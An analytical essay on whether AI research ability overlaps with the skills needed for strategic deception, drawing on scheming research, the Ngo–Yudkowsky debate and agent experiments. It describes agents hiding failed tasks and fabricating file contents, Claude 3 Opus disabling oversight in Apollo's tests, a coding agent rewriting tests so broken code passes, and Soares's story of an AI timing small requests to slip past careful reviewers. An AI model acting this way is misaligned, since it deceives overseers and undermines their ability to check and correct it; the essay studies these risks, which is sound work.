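# Shared component skills between open-ended scientific research and strategic deception

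## What research ability and strategic deception are

In open-ended research, the researcher has to choose the question, the method and when to stop. Strategic deception is deliberately causing or maintaining a false belief in someone because that belief serves a goal. AI developers are trying to build systems that can do open-ended research, and many researchers worry about systems that can strategically deceive the people in charge of them. Both activities seem to require long plans, an understanding of what other people think, careful handling of rival hypotheses, and persistence. If so, an AI that can do open-ended research may already have most of the skills strategic deception requires. We call this the overlap argument.

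The degree of overlap matters because some AI developers plan to have AI systems do much of the research on making AI safe. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) includes sabotage of that research among its threat scenarios. A model could produce subtly flawed findings or hide useful ones. An overseer is a person or system that checks an AI's work and can correct, retrain or stop it. If a model can do useful research before it has the skills to deceive its overseers, then for a time it can help with safety research and they can largely trust its reports. If the skills arrive together, there is no such period, and the overseers must rely on detecting deception or on the model being unwilling to deceive them.

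### Open-ended research and specified tasks

An engineering task can be hard without being research. Making a model train faster without losing accuracy may take an expert weeks, but whoever set the task has already defined success, so an AI can try a thousand variations and keep whichever scores best. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that an AI cannot use this kind of hill-climbing to choose which hypotheses to test, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognise that an approach has failed and it should start over.

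In their experiment, they took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent, a language model that can run code and use tools over many steps. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing credit. The original papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions close to the authors' own but tested them on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets, gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours, and answered criticism by adding caveats.

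Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the work they graded. But a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same failures. So success at specified tasks is weak evidence that a model has the skills the overlap argument is about.

### Strategic deception and its neighbours

Deception is harder to identify because the same words can have different causes. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model telling a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The model may lack the facts and produce a plausible sentence. It may have the facts but agree with what the user seems to believe, because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief serves. Only the last case is strategic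 deception. Before using that term, Shi and colleagues ask for evidence, beyond a single false statement, that the system pursues an objective, that it represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance that objective, and that it selected its output on that basis.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, defines strategic deception in much the same way. Its *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) includes failed attempts to deceive, but excludes pathological liars who tell different people different things for no purpose and models that flatter users only because their training data contained flattery.

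An honest error can mislead a reader as badly as deception can. The agents in the Kirgis experiment presented negative results as substantive findings, even though their tests were too small to detect much. A trusting reader would have come away with a false belief. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to poor judgement about when a problem is solved. If they are right, the agents were mistaken rather than deceptive, because they gained nothing from the reader's false belief.

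Some researchers define deception without referring to intention. In *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) call a signal deceptive when it gives the receiver a belief at odds with the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. They distinguish deception from errors that happen to benefit the sender by checking whether the misleading signal becomes more likely as its benefit rises, recurs in similar situations, and changes what the receiver does. This definition suits experimenters, who cannot observe intentions. But it requires less than a definition that includes "deliberately", so evidence collected under it needs further checking before it counts as evidence of strategic deception.

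The two approaches classify reward hacking differently. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task's grader without doing what the task's designer wanted. Suppose a coding agent rewrites the tests that check its program, so that a broken program passes. Chen and colleagues count this as deceptive because they allow an evaluation system to be the receiver. If deception requires someone to hold a false belief, the agent has not yet deceived anyone, because a test script has no beliefs. It deceives when it tells its supervisor that the program works so that the supervisor will accept the program.

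Scheming is a kind of strategic deception in which an AI hides its aims from the people who train or supervise it so that it can pursue those aims later or unseen. Balesni and colleagues describe it as misaligned (the AI's objectives differ from those its developers intended), covert and strategic. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), uses the word more narrowly for a model that performs well in training as a way of gaining power later, as opposed to one that simply seeks the reward. Both would score well in training, which is much of why they are hard to tell apart.

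An AI can lie deliberately without scheming. *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* describes a system whose reward rises with a bank account's balance and which learns to email strangers deliberate lies until they wire it money. The system could do this without situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is, how its developers trained it, and whether they are testing it or using it. (Evaluation awareness is the part of situational awareness that involves recognising tests.) A schemer needs situational awareness because it has to know that it has overseers before it can hide anything from them. A model that lies to customers because its designers told it to is not scheming either, since it isn't hiding any aims from the designers.

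### What it means to share a skill

A component skill is an ability that is part of a larger competence and can be described and tested separately. Saying that two competences share such a skill can mean three things.

A "shared component skill" can mean that both tasks require a skill of the same description. For example, a goalkeeper and a pastry cook both need good timing, but the ability to judge when to dive may not help someone judge when to open the oven.

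A shared component skill can mean a shared mechanism, where both tasks use the same internal machinery. For example, swimming and playing the trumpet both depend on the lungs, so pneumonia impairs both.

Sharing a skill can also mean transfer, where training on one task measurably improves performance on the other. For example, someone who has learned Spanish usually needs fewer lessons to reach a given level in Italian.

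Two tasks can share a demand without sharing a mechanism, and they can share a mechanism without practice at one improving the other, which is called transfer. For example, a year of swimming will barely improve a beginner's trumpet playing, even though both activities use the same lungs, because beginners are held back mostly by lip control rather than breath. Comparing task descriptions is enough to show a shared demand. Showing a shared mechanism requires looking inside the system, or disabling a part and seeing what fails. Showing transfer requires a training experiment with tests before and after. The overlap argument depends on at least one of shared mechanism and transfer, because a model could need separate mechanisms to meet the same demand in research and in deception, and could have developed only one of them.

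### The failed replication

Suppose an AI is running a six-week materials project. By the end of the third week, its main result is that a small change to a ceramic's recipe makes it conduct noticeably better. In the fourth week, it makes fresh batches, and they don't show the improvement. Its supervisor, a scientist who reads a weekly summary and seldom opens the raw data, will decide whether the project continues. The AI can report the failure or hide it to keep the project going.

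Shi and colleagues distinguish fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", their term for true statements that mislead. The AI could hide the new batches' results in any of these ways. It could invent a successful new batch, leave the new batches out of the summary, or truthfully write that the effect appeared in every batch of the original series. Most testing of AI models focuses on fabrication. All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed test for it, while nine test for omission and only three touch on distortion.

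Agents already file reports with this shape. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks in which something was wrong, such as a broken file reader or a document that did not exist. Their definition compares two verdicts on the same task, each 0 for failure or 1 for success. Write Φ(*R*, *g*) for the verdict on goal *g* that the agent's final report *R* supports, and Φ(*τ*, *g*) for the verdict that the full record of its actions, *τ*, supports. Upward deception occurs when

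Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*),

which, with only two values available, means that the report looks like success and the record shows failure. When the file reader was broken, GPT-4.1 did best and still failed to mention the problem in 27.5% of cases. Kimi-K2 failed to mention it in 97.5%. Some agents made up the contents of a file they could not download and saved the result as if it were the real thing.

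The inequality does not include what the agent thinks its user believes. Guo and colleagues also found that strict output formats made the behaviour much more common. That finding fits a model that fills in whatever the format requires at least as well as it fits one that works out how to fool its user. Their result shows that agents hide failures, but not how many of those agents did so strategically.

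Here is what the two courses would ask of the AI in the materials project.

| Skill | To report the failure | To hide the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Planning over weeks | Schedule the repeat batches; decide whether to stop | Keep the project running with the failure out of sight |
| Managing hypotheses | Work out whether the first result or the repeat was at fault | Do the same, and also track a false account and what would contradict it |
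| Modelling other people | Know what the supervisor needs in order to decide | Predict what the supervisor believes, will check and will find odd |
| Persistence | Carry on through setbacks; drop the claim when the data go against it | Hold on to continuation as a goal whatever the data show |
| Communication | Explain the failure clearly | Give a convincing account that fits the visible records |
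| Knowledge of oversight | Know where to send the report | Know which records the supervisor reads and what disclosure would lead to |
| Concealment | None | Remove traces, or explain them away |

The skills in the top five rows appear to overlap, but even there the entries differ, since the honest AI keeps one account of its data while the deceptive AI keeps two. In the bottom two rows, being honest requires almost nothing. A table like this can show only that both activities demand the same skills. It also leaves out the AI's readiness to mislead its supervisor without being asked, because that is a disposition, not a skill.

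### Two published lists

Chen and colleagues sort the abilities that deception requires into perceiving, planning and performing. This order follows the steps of a deceptive act, from noticing an opportunity to devising a plan and carrying it out. Perceiving covers self-knowledge, world-modelling (predicting causes and effects), situational awareness, and theory of mind, which is the ability to represent what others believe, want and intend, including false beliefs. Planning covers long-term planning, strategic reasoning and goal-directedness. Performing covers persuasion and tool use.

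Apollo Research's list is shorter and specific to scheming. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a talk on the organisation's experiments, Meinke (2025) gives three requirements. The model must have a goal and be able to pursue it coherently. It must have situational awareness, by which Meinke means understanding that its developers did not intend the goal, are monitoring the model, and would get in its way. Finally, it must combine the goal with this awareness and conclude that it should undermine its developers.

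The experiments tested that last step on its own. In one, the researchers told a model to put public transport ahead of general traffic flow. They left a note among the files it had to read, in which its developers said they cared more about general traffic, had a monitoring system in place, and would shut the model off if it did anything else. Claude 3 Opus sometimes disabled the monitoring before it acted. This is evidence that the model could draw the conclusion once the researchers had supplied the goal and the awareness, but it does not show whether the model would have acquired those two by itself.

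The lists overlap despite their different lengths. Both include goal-directedness and situational awareness, and Apollo's third requirement is strategic reasoning about the overseer. Other researchers identify similar components. Carlsmith names situational awareness, goals that extend beyond the current training episode, and the pursuit of reward as a means to power. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* contains five tests of a model's ability to reason about and get around oversight, and eleven of its ability to reason about itself and its surroundings.

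Theory of mind, persuasion and tool use appear only in the longer list, by Chen and colleagues. One reason is that they describe deception of every kind, and their list includes both abilities that deception requires and abilities that make it more effective. The example of the email fraudster with no situational awareness shows that deception in general does not require all nine abilities. Apollo's requirements describe how a model could come to scheme at all, and a model could meet all of them and still deceive people poorly.

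How strong the overlap looks depends largely on which list one uses. The honest course in the materials project already uses most of the nine abilities. Chen and colleagues make this connection for long-term planning, which they call crucial for scientific research and also a foundation for sustained deception. The honest course uses only one of Apollo's three requirements, the coherent pursuit of a goal. An AI can report a failed replication without knowing that anyone monitors it or considering whether its developers intended its goal.

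## The argument that research ability brings deceptive ability with it

The overlap argument turns these comparisons of skills into a prediction about which AI systems will be able to deceive. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Open-ended research requires long-term planning, managing hypotheses, modelling other people, and persistence.
2. Strategic deception requires the same four skills plus a small remainder, such as knowing how oversight works and removing traces.
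3. A model that has learned a skill for research can use it for deception.
4. So a model that can do open-ended research can very nearly deceive strategically.

The premises about what research and deception require amount to the claim that both need some of the same skills. The premise about reusing a skill adds that the same mechanism in a model can serve both. For this to be true, whatever schedules the repeat batches in the materials project must also be able to schedule a cover-up. The premise would be supported if training a model on research alone made it better at deceiving people.

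In this argument, "requires" could mean that no possible mind could do research without these skills, or only that the first research-capable models we are likely to build will have them. The weaker reading is enough for the conclusion and is much easier to defend. By using the word "nearly", the argument also assumes that a model with most of the parts of an ability has most of the ability. This can be false, since a car without a steering wheel has nearly all the parts of a working car but can't be steered.

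### Red cars and blue cars

In September 2021, AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discussed a closely related argument in two long chat sessions. MIRI published the logs. They asked whether an AI could do enough research to help make AI safe before it became able to take over the world, so manipulating people came up mainly as something a dangerous system would be good at. Yudkowsky asked readers not to describe any of his points as his "main" one, because he had chosen them to answer Ngo and would have given someone else different ones.

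Ngo suggested that developers might build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less agentic. By "agentic" he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them for a long time. Yudkowsky answered that people ask for an AI that does one thing and not another because they don't see what the two things have in common. He compared this to asking for a system that drives red cars very well but isn't even close to being able to drive blue ones. Training will find very similar patterns for both, so the developer gets both abilities whether they want them or not. A developer could perhaps ask for a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to.

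Yudkowsky thought such tasks share a kind of search, in which a system looks for actions whose results score well. The actions are lines of mathematics in a proof and sentences in a lie. A line scores well if it brings the proof closer to the theorem, and a sentence scores well if the listener ends up doing what the liar wants. Hard problems contain many subproblems, and he expected training to find one set of overlapping patterns that solves all of them before it found a separate solution for each.

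As evidence, Yudkowsky pointed out that humans can design cars even though they have a visual cortex but no car-design cortex. He also cited his earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who thought AI would need separate training in many domains. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, later generalised across subjects more than even Yudkowsky had argued AI would, and with a simpler architecture.

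This evidence shows that one mechanism can serve many tasks, but not that the same mechanism serves research and deception. The car comparison can't show that either, because a car's colour doesn't affect how it is driven, and we don't know whether the differences between research and deception matter as little. Reversing with a trailer is also driving, but people who have driven for twenty years often jack-knife the trailer on their first try, because it turns the opposite way from the steering wheel.

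Yudkowsky said that someone could in principle build a red-car driver that is totally incapable of driving blue cars. His claim was about the first red-car driver that gradient descent happens to produce. (Gradient descent, the standard way of training AI models, repeatedly adjusts their internal numbers to reduce their errors.) He therefore needs only the weaker reading of "requires", and a single clever design that can do research but cannot deceive would not refute him.

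### Two opposite biases

Ngo then tried a simpler case. Suppose developers train an AI only to prove theorems, perhaps by having one system set problems for another. His intuition was that it could go far beyond human level without having any goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky told him that his estimates had a predictable bias. Humans prove theorems by reusing reasoning that they also apply to chipping handaxes and to other humans. Someone who knew how this reuse works, he said, would find it more plausible that theorem-proving would generalise to chipping handaxes and manipulating humans. In his view, Ngo imagined the skills as more separate than they are because he did not know what theorem-proving involves. (Yudkowsky later allowed that formal mathematics might be an exception.)

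Ngo answered that evolution and AI training are different enough to matter. Human ancestors had to survive rather than solve maths problems, and evolution has done very little to optimise human brains for science. He argued that an AI that matches Einstein at science should therefore be significantly easier to build than one that is equally good at taking over the world, which is closer to what humans evolved to do. The same reasoning applies to deception. People dealt with rivals long before anyone did science, which would explain why human scientists can also lie. An AI that learns science first might not have that experience with rivals.

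Yudkowsky agreed that this was literally true "in a certain broad sense". But he thought Ngo would overestimate how far developers can push the science before the dangerous abilities appear, as long as Ngo didn't know what the two have in common. Yudkowsky also thought that a weaker general system, at the level of a "village idiot" and trained only on domains like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about a system at Einstein's level. Both men therefore accepted that there could be some gap between useful work and danger, but they disagreed about how wide it is.

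Ngo asked what science and taking over the world have in common. Yudkowsky said that he'd had little luck explaining this to anyone, which was why he was arguing that the bias should exist even for people who don't know the specifics. Ngo then pointed to an opposite bias, that people tend to lump different human capabilities together when they don't know the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky agreed and gave an example. Someone who knew nothing about eyes, ears and the parts of the brain that serve them would be too ready to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear.

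Neither bias settles much. If we don't know the mechanisms behind two skills, we may think the skills are more separate than they are or more alike, and we can't tell which error is larger without knowing something about those mechanisms. In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that flashes of scientific insight depend on the same goal-directed processes as deliberate work. He compared them to the hands of a watch, which might seem to move for unrelated reasons until someone opens the case and finds one battery and one timing mechanism. The watch is a good illustration of a shared mechanism, but a car's speedometer and fuel gauge also sit side by side, and they take their readings from separate sensors.

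Ngo gave an example of details moving him away from Yudkowsky's position. He once found it fairly compelling that AI would advance suddenly because humans had advanced suddenly by evolutionary standards. After looking into the history, he attributed part of the human advance to a sharp cultural shift that won't be present in AI training. But later in the same conversation, thinking through the steps needed to invent nanotechnology made Yudkowsky's position more compelling to him. So learning more does not reliably push people toward the view that the skills overlap.

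Ngo came closest to the subject of deception when he asked about the people who would carry out an AI's plans. He asked whether developers could train a system to spend 99% of its time solving the actual problem and only 1% working out how to manipulate those people. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would not divide its thinking that way, because both activities are ways of producing outputs that lead to results. He added that a system that designs nanotechnology and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. This argument is convincing for a system far more capable than its overseers, but a model about as good as a human researcher might produce only a poor lie with 1% of its effort.

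Ngo also proposed measuring how much extra reward an AI engineer gets from starting to model humans, compared with getting better at engineering. In the materials project, modelling the supervisor adds very little reward if instruments grade the ceramics, but it may add a lot if the supervisor grades the weekly summaries. Yudkowsky objected that abilities don't have to arise from direct reward, since humans can build nuclear power plants even though none of their ancestors had more children by building them. The objection is fair, but Ngo's measure would still show where developers are directly rewarding AIs for modelling humans.

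### Deception from ordinary thinking

Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the conversations, later described in detail how general problem-solving could turn into deception. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), posted under the name So8res, he imagined an AI that designs a new kind of bacterium and sends instructions to a laboratory. Its developers have trained it to shut down any thought that leads toward deceiving them.

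The AI prepares an unusually long batch of instructions and checks it for problems. It notices from past records that longer batches cause longer delays, and it estimates that this one has more than a 1% chance of locking up the laboratory for 200 years. The delays happen because humans review long batches, but the AI can't consider this, because thinking about the review is too close to thinking about how to avoid it. So it treats the delay like any other obstacle and looks for a way to avoid it.

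The AI's attempts keep stalling as its training shuts down one thought after another. Another part of the AI detects this and tries a method that has solved other problems, which is to restate the problem in an abstract form, solve it there, and translate the answer back. The abstract form is a network of points and connections, like those the AI uses for strategy games. Some points represent the operators, and some connections record how carefully each operator tends to check the AI's work. The AI searches the network and finds that it should wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so much smaller requests first.

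None of these moves looks deceptive alone. Good researchers check their plans for flaws, notice patterns in delays and restate problems when they get stuck. Soares argues that developers can train an AI to avoid obviously deceptive thoughts without much loss of ability, but that they would cripple it if they stopped it from combining useful thinking habits in new ways. In his view, deceiving the operators really would help the AI achieve its objectives, and a system that is good at exploiting useful facts will tend to exploit this one too. Developers could try to change the situation so that deception would not help. Otherwise they would have to understand the AI's thinking well enough to notice when harmless habits begin to combine into deception.

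Soares calls his story fanciful and expects real AI thinking to be stranger. Even on its own terms, the story is a doubtful case of strategic deception. Shi and colleagues ask for evidence that a system represents misleading someone as a way to advance its objective. The AI in the story has the information that operators check its work, some more carefully than others, because it builds that into the network. But Soares describes it searching for a route past them, much as it would in a strategy game. He doesn't describe it representing what the operators believe or planning to give them a false belief.

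In the materials project, the AI would have to know what the supervisor believes and what would make them suspicious. Restating the problem as a network wouldn't give the AI that knowledge. Soares plausibly explains how an AI could reuse planning and problem-solving to escape scrutiny, but he doesn't show that it could understand other people well enough to keep them believing something false.

Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center who commented on a draft, thought the story looked like an AI failing to understand the consequences of its own actions. Soares disagreed because he thinks the difficulty is that an AI may understand its own reasoning but not care about reporting it. Xu also asked why an AI that could not think directly about deception would end up with something as exotic as a network search instead of something more mundane. Soares agreed that the question was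 reasonable and left it open.

### What would count against the argument

Soares warns that an AI's honesty while it is immature would be little evidence that it will stay honest, because it might stop once it can find more abstract ways to gain the benefits of deception. He may be right, but then even a long run of honest models would not weaken his argument.

In the parable *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, a critic predicts that a Ponzi scheme will go bust but can't say when, so the scheme's spokesperson calls the theory unfalsifiable. But an investigator could test the theory before any collapse by checking the company's accounts to see whether it pays old investors with new investors' money. People who predict that research ability will bring deceptive ability need similar evidence that they can check before the deception appears.

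To test Soares's argument, experimenters could train a series of increasingly capable models not to deceive their overseers in ordinary language. They could then give the models tasks where deception would help them succeed, only some of which can be restated in an abstract form. If Soares is right, deception should become more common as general problem-solving improves, especially on the tasks that models can restate. If it did not become more common across a wide range of ability, that would count against him. He also suggests that extending the ban on deceptive thoughts to the abstract format might make the AI worse at strategy games. If developers could do this without that loss, the trade-off he describes would look less serious.

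Yudkowsky said that a system that drives red cars should need only "a few alterations" to drive blue ones. To test whether the same is true of research and deception, experimenters could take a model that does original research well and one that does not, and measure how much further training each needs before it can deceive an alert overseer. If the research model needs much less, that would support the comparison. If both need about the same amount, learning to do research has taught the model little that helps it deceive. The models would have to be alike in other respects, such as size and general knowledge, or the experimenters could mistake a general advantage for an effect of research ability.

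Yudkowsky's distinction between shallow and deep thinking makes the evidence harder to interpret. By shallow thinking he meant memorising huge numbers of patterns, as he thought GPT-3 did. In the later conversation, he said he could imagine a system being a skilled scientist by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, though this would surprise him. But he also said that if training ever produced a model with credible hypotheses about nanotechnology, its developers had probably trained it past the point where its thinking was shallow enough to be safe.

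This risks circularity. If success at research counts as proof of deep thinking, no successful researcher can count as a shallow thinker, so someone has to measure depth separately. In the September conversation, Yudkowsky suggested testing whether the system fails on an example slightly outside its training data, and Ngo roughly agreed. Researchers would need to run that test, and record what they expect from it, before they find out how well the system deceives people.

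### When one part is missing

Ngo thought a model might lack a skill simply because nobody had trained it in that skill. He imagined an AI that has learned to run experiments lasting hours or days and is very good at understanding the data, but forgets what it is doing when it runs for a week or a month, because its training never required long-term memory. Yudkowsky answered with the example of the language model Transformer-XL, which he recalled had trained on passages of about 380 tokens, or pieces of text, and then handled about 4,000. Ngo said the tenfold increase did not surprise him. Neither knew how far this kind of generalization extends.

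How much a missing skill matters depends on how the skills combine. Suppose that deception has six components, each scored from 0 to 1, and that a model scores 0.9 on five of them and 0.1 on the sixth. If deception needs every component, we can multiply the scores:

0.9⁵ × 0.1 ≈ 0.06.

If strength in one component can make up for weakness in another, we can average them:

(5 × 0.9 + 0.1) / 6 ≈ 0.77.

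With the same five strong skills, the model is almost unable to deceive under one rule and quite good at it under the other. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has measured six such scores and real skills probably combine in a more complicated way. The table also shows what happens as the weak skill improves while the other five stay at 0.9.

| Score on the weak skill | If every part is needed | If parts can substitute |
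|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.90 |

The overlap argument moves from "has nearly all the skills" to "can nearly deceive", which assumes that skills average, so that strength in one makes up for weakness in another. Ngo's example of the forgetful scientist assumes that they multiply, because excellent reasoning does not rescue a month-long plan that the AI has forgotten. Both rules seem to apply in places in the materials project. An AI that writes persuasively might explain away a suspicious gap in the records. But good writing won't help much if the AI leaves the failed batches in plain view because it doesn't know that the supervisor sometimes opens the raw data.

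In the later conversation, Yudkowsky said that science requires having all the "lego blocks" available, which fits multiplication. If so, a model that does research unaided must have every skill that research needs, and this helps the overlap argument. But if deception works the same way, the small remainder in the argument's second premise could be enough to prevent it. The agents in the Kirgis experiment did all the engineering, but their papers still failed because of their poor judgement. Yudkowsky could reply that the sixth score would not stay at 0.1, because the same patterns of search underlie all six skills and improve them together. The disagreement would then again be about whether the skills share a mechanism.

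The multiplication rule also gives reason for concern, because a model could look harmless until shortly before it became dangerous. In the table, fixing the one weak skill makes the model about nine times better at deception. If six components all improve from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9, their product rises from about 0.02 to 0.12 and then to 0.53. Rohin Shah, who had summarised the debate for an AI safety newsletter, said in a follow-up discussion with Yudkowsky that he expected AI thinking to become less shallow gradually. He took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change. If the multiplication rule is roughly right, gradual progress in the components could still produce a fairly sudden change in the ability to deceive.

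Ngo argued that we should expect fewer sudden changes in AI's effects on the world because humans will fill in for whatever AIs can't do. This works well for research, where a scientist can keep notes for an AI that forgets what it did last week. But it works much less well for deception, because the people overseeing the AI won't knowingly help it deceive them. A model could therefore contribute to important research while people cover for its weakest skill, and still be unable to deceive those people.

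## Long-term planning and persistence

Ngo's imagined scientist can run a good experiment but forgets what it is doing after a week. "Long-term planning" therefore covers several abilities, and a system can have one without the others. A long-term planner has to break a distant goal into steps, recover when something unforeseen blocks one of them, and keep pursuing the same goal even when an easier one is available. A satnav, for example, can find a new route after every missed turn, but it relies on the driver to keep pursuing the destination.

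In the materials project, the honest AI is trying to find out whether the new recipe really makes the ceramic conduct better. It plans to make fresh batches and measure them, and sets aside two weeks to find out why they differ from the old ones. If the furnace fails in week five, it books another furnace or makes smaller samples. It has kept its goal if, in week six, it is still trying to answer the original question and not just finish a tidy report.

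The deceptive AI's goal is to keep the project running. It plans to leave the failed batches out of Friday's summary and to have something promising to show the week after. If the supervisor unexpectedly asks for a fresh sample, it has to improvise an excuse. In week six, after many days of ordinary work, it still has to hide what it hid in week four.

These descriptions match well, except that the honest AI's obstacle is a furnace, while the deceptive AI's obstacle is a person, who can become suspicious of a bad excuse.

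### From novel science to the pursuit of outcomes

Gillen and Barnett (2024) argue in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* that an AI needs these abilities to do sufficiently hard science, meaning projects on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project.

The argument starts with how people specify such a task. Someone who knows how to bake a cake can give a recipe, but nobody knows the steps for curing cancer, so people can only describe the result they want, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.

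Researchers face new and varied obstacles. They discover that they lack a skill they need, run short of a resource, or have to decide which side of a messy debate has the better data. During the Manhattan Project, scientists had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to estimate integrals too complicated to work out directly.

Developers can't give an AI a ready-made answer to every such obstacle, because there are too many and nobody knows in advance what they will be. Computing thousands of answers would also be wasteful when the AI will need only a few. So an AI that succeeds must work out its strategies as it goes. Good strategies all lead to the result, so to tell a good new strategy from a bad one, the AI needs some way of recognising which actions lead there.

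Gillen and Barnett conclude that such an AI will be approximately "consequentialist". They use the word to mean that people can predict the AI's behaviour fairly well by assuming that it picks actions to bring about some outcome, not that it follows the moral theory of that name. They define a goal as consequentialist if whether the AI has achieved it depends only on the future state of the world, and not on what the AI did to get there.

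"Find a ceramic that conducts 20% better" is a consequentialist goal, because a tester can judge the ceramic without knowing how the AI made it. Gillen and Barnett would call "Report every batch in the week you test it" a constraint, since we judge it by what the AI does along the way. "Keep the project running" is also a consequentialist goal, and an AI could achieve it through deception. Judged by that goal alone, a project that continues because the AI hid the bad batches is as successful as one that continues because the data are good.

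Developers can add constraints, but Gillen and Barnett think simple ones leave loopholes. An AI forbidden to state falsehoods can still choose which facts to reveal, as in the true but misleading summary that Shi and colleagues call pragmatic distortion. A better rule would depend on whether talking to the AI made the supervisor's beliefs less true. But such a rule is about an outcome, and the AI would have to keep track of the supervisor's beliefs to follow it.

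Gillen and Barnett don't rule out constraints that work, and they don't claim that a capable AI must pursue its goal by any means necessary. They also treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. For example, a walking robot might recover from a gentle poke but not a hard shove.

The overlap argument is weakest on how far recovery from one obstacle predicts recovery from another. If an AI has overcome a hundred obstacles, Gillen and Barnett expect it to overcome the next one, provided that it is of roughly the same kind. A broken furnace and a contaminated powder are plausibly of the same kind, but a doubtful supervisor is much less clearly so, because someone who is good at solving technical problems may still be bad at dealing with people.

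### How much science needs a pursuer of outcomes?

The argument applies to AIs that carry out whole projects, but much useful work may not require AIs to do this. Kirgis and colleagues accept that AI could speed up AI research without fully automating the open-ended parts.

Some evidence suggests that this is already happening. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent nearly three months in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. As Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at nearly twice its earlier pace, and that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI. Anthropic's staff said that research advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions. METR called its estimates very uncertain, and outsiders can't check them properly because Anthropic removed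 most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

Gillen and Barnett would reply that people slow the work down. To direct an AI's learning, a person has to understand both the problem and what the AI can't yet do. If the person just approves whatever the AI asks to learn next, the AI is in effect directing itself. But their standard for useful AI alignment research is a thirtyfold speedup, and Anthropic's gain was about twofold. Assistants might provide the twofold gain without pursuing any outcome for longer than an afternoon, even if a thirtyfold gain would need a system that runs whole projects. Nobody knows at what speedup between the two such a system would become necessary.

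Ngo raised a similar question two years before Gillen and Barnett. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Raemon, 2022) set out the worry that most plans that might cure cancer involve pursuing outcomes and acquiring resources. In the comments, Ngo suggested replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, but it clearly fails for chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without endangering anyone. Ngo was willing to suppose that it works for taking over the galaxy, and asked why curing cancer belongs with the dangerous tasks.

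A commenter called DaemonicSigil answered that danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Ngo asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half, twice or ten times that level. DaemonicSigil admitted that no one knows the threshold, but offered an example that should be above it, a company that has to sell a real product in a competitive industry. In DaemonicSigil's view, outwitting competitors is not a very big step from outwitting humans in general.

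I find it telling that the example needed competitors.

 A long project with no opponents, like improving a ceramic, gives an AI plenty of practice at planning and none at outwitting anyone.

Soares also replied, arguing that the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a full plan in advance. In biology, each experiment depends on the result of the last one, and a plan that covered every possible result would quickly become enormous. The plan therefore has to include something that reasons as it goes. This supports Gillen and Barnett's claim about working out strategies along the way, but it doesn't answer Ngo, because a harmless two-week experiment also requires this kind of reasoning.

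As in his conversations with Yudkowsky, Ngo hoped that AI would be better at science than at taking over the world. He said humans are the other way round, since they took over the world without having solved the Riemann hypothesis. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge have now proved it. If so, AI has helped with a task where Ngo guessed the argument for danger fails. But DaemonicSigil also thought a safe system could probably solve it, because mathematics is isolated from the real world, so we can't tell from the proof which of them is right about cancer.

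### How far current agents get

In the Kirgis experiment, the agents were good at breaking a project into steps and at fixing local faults. When one agent's rented processors kept crashing, it traced the problem to a missing directory and repaired it. But the agents were much worse at rethinking a whole project.

One agent was studying the personas that language models adopt. It planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other had to design a detector for changes in the character of the data given to a model. It tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it replaced its goal with one it could reach and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The experiment may have encouraged this by requiring a paper and giving the agent no option to abstain.

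Both agents also drifted from their instructions. They acknowledged rules about how long to explore and then ignored them, and both papers exceeded the page limit. Kirgis and colleagues partly blame compaction, in which the software condenses an agent's earlier work to make room for more.

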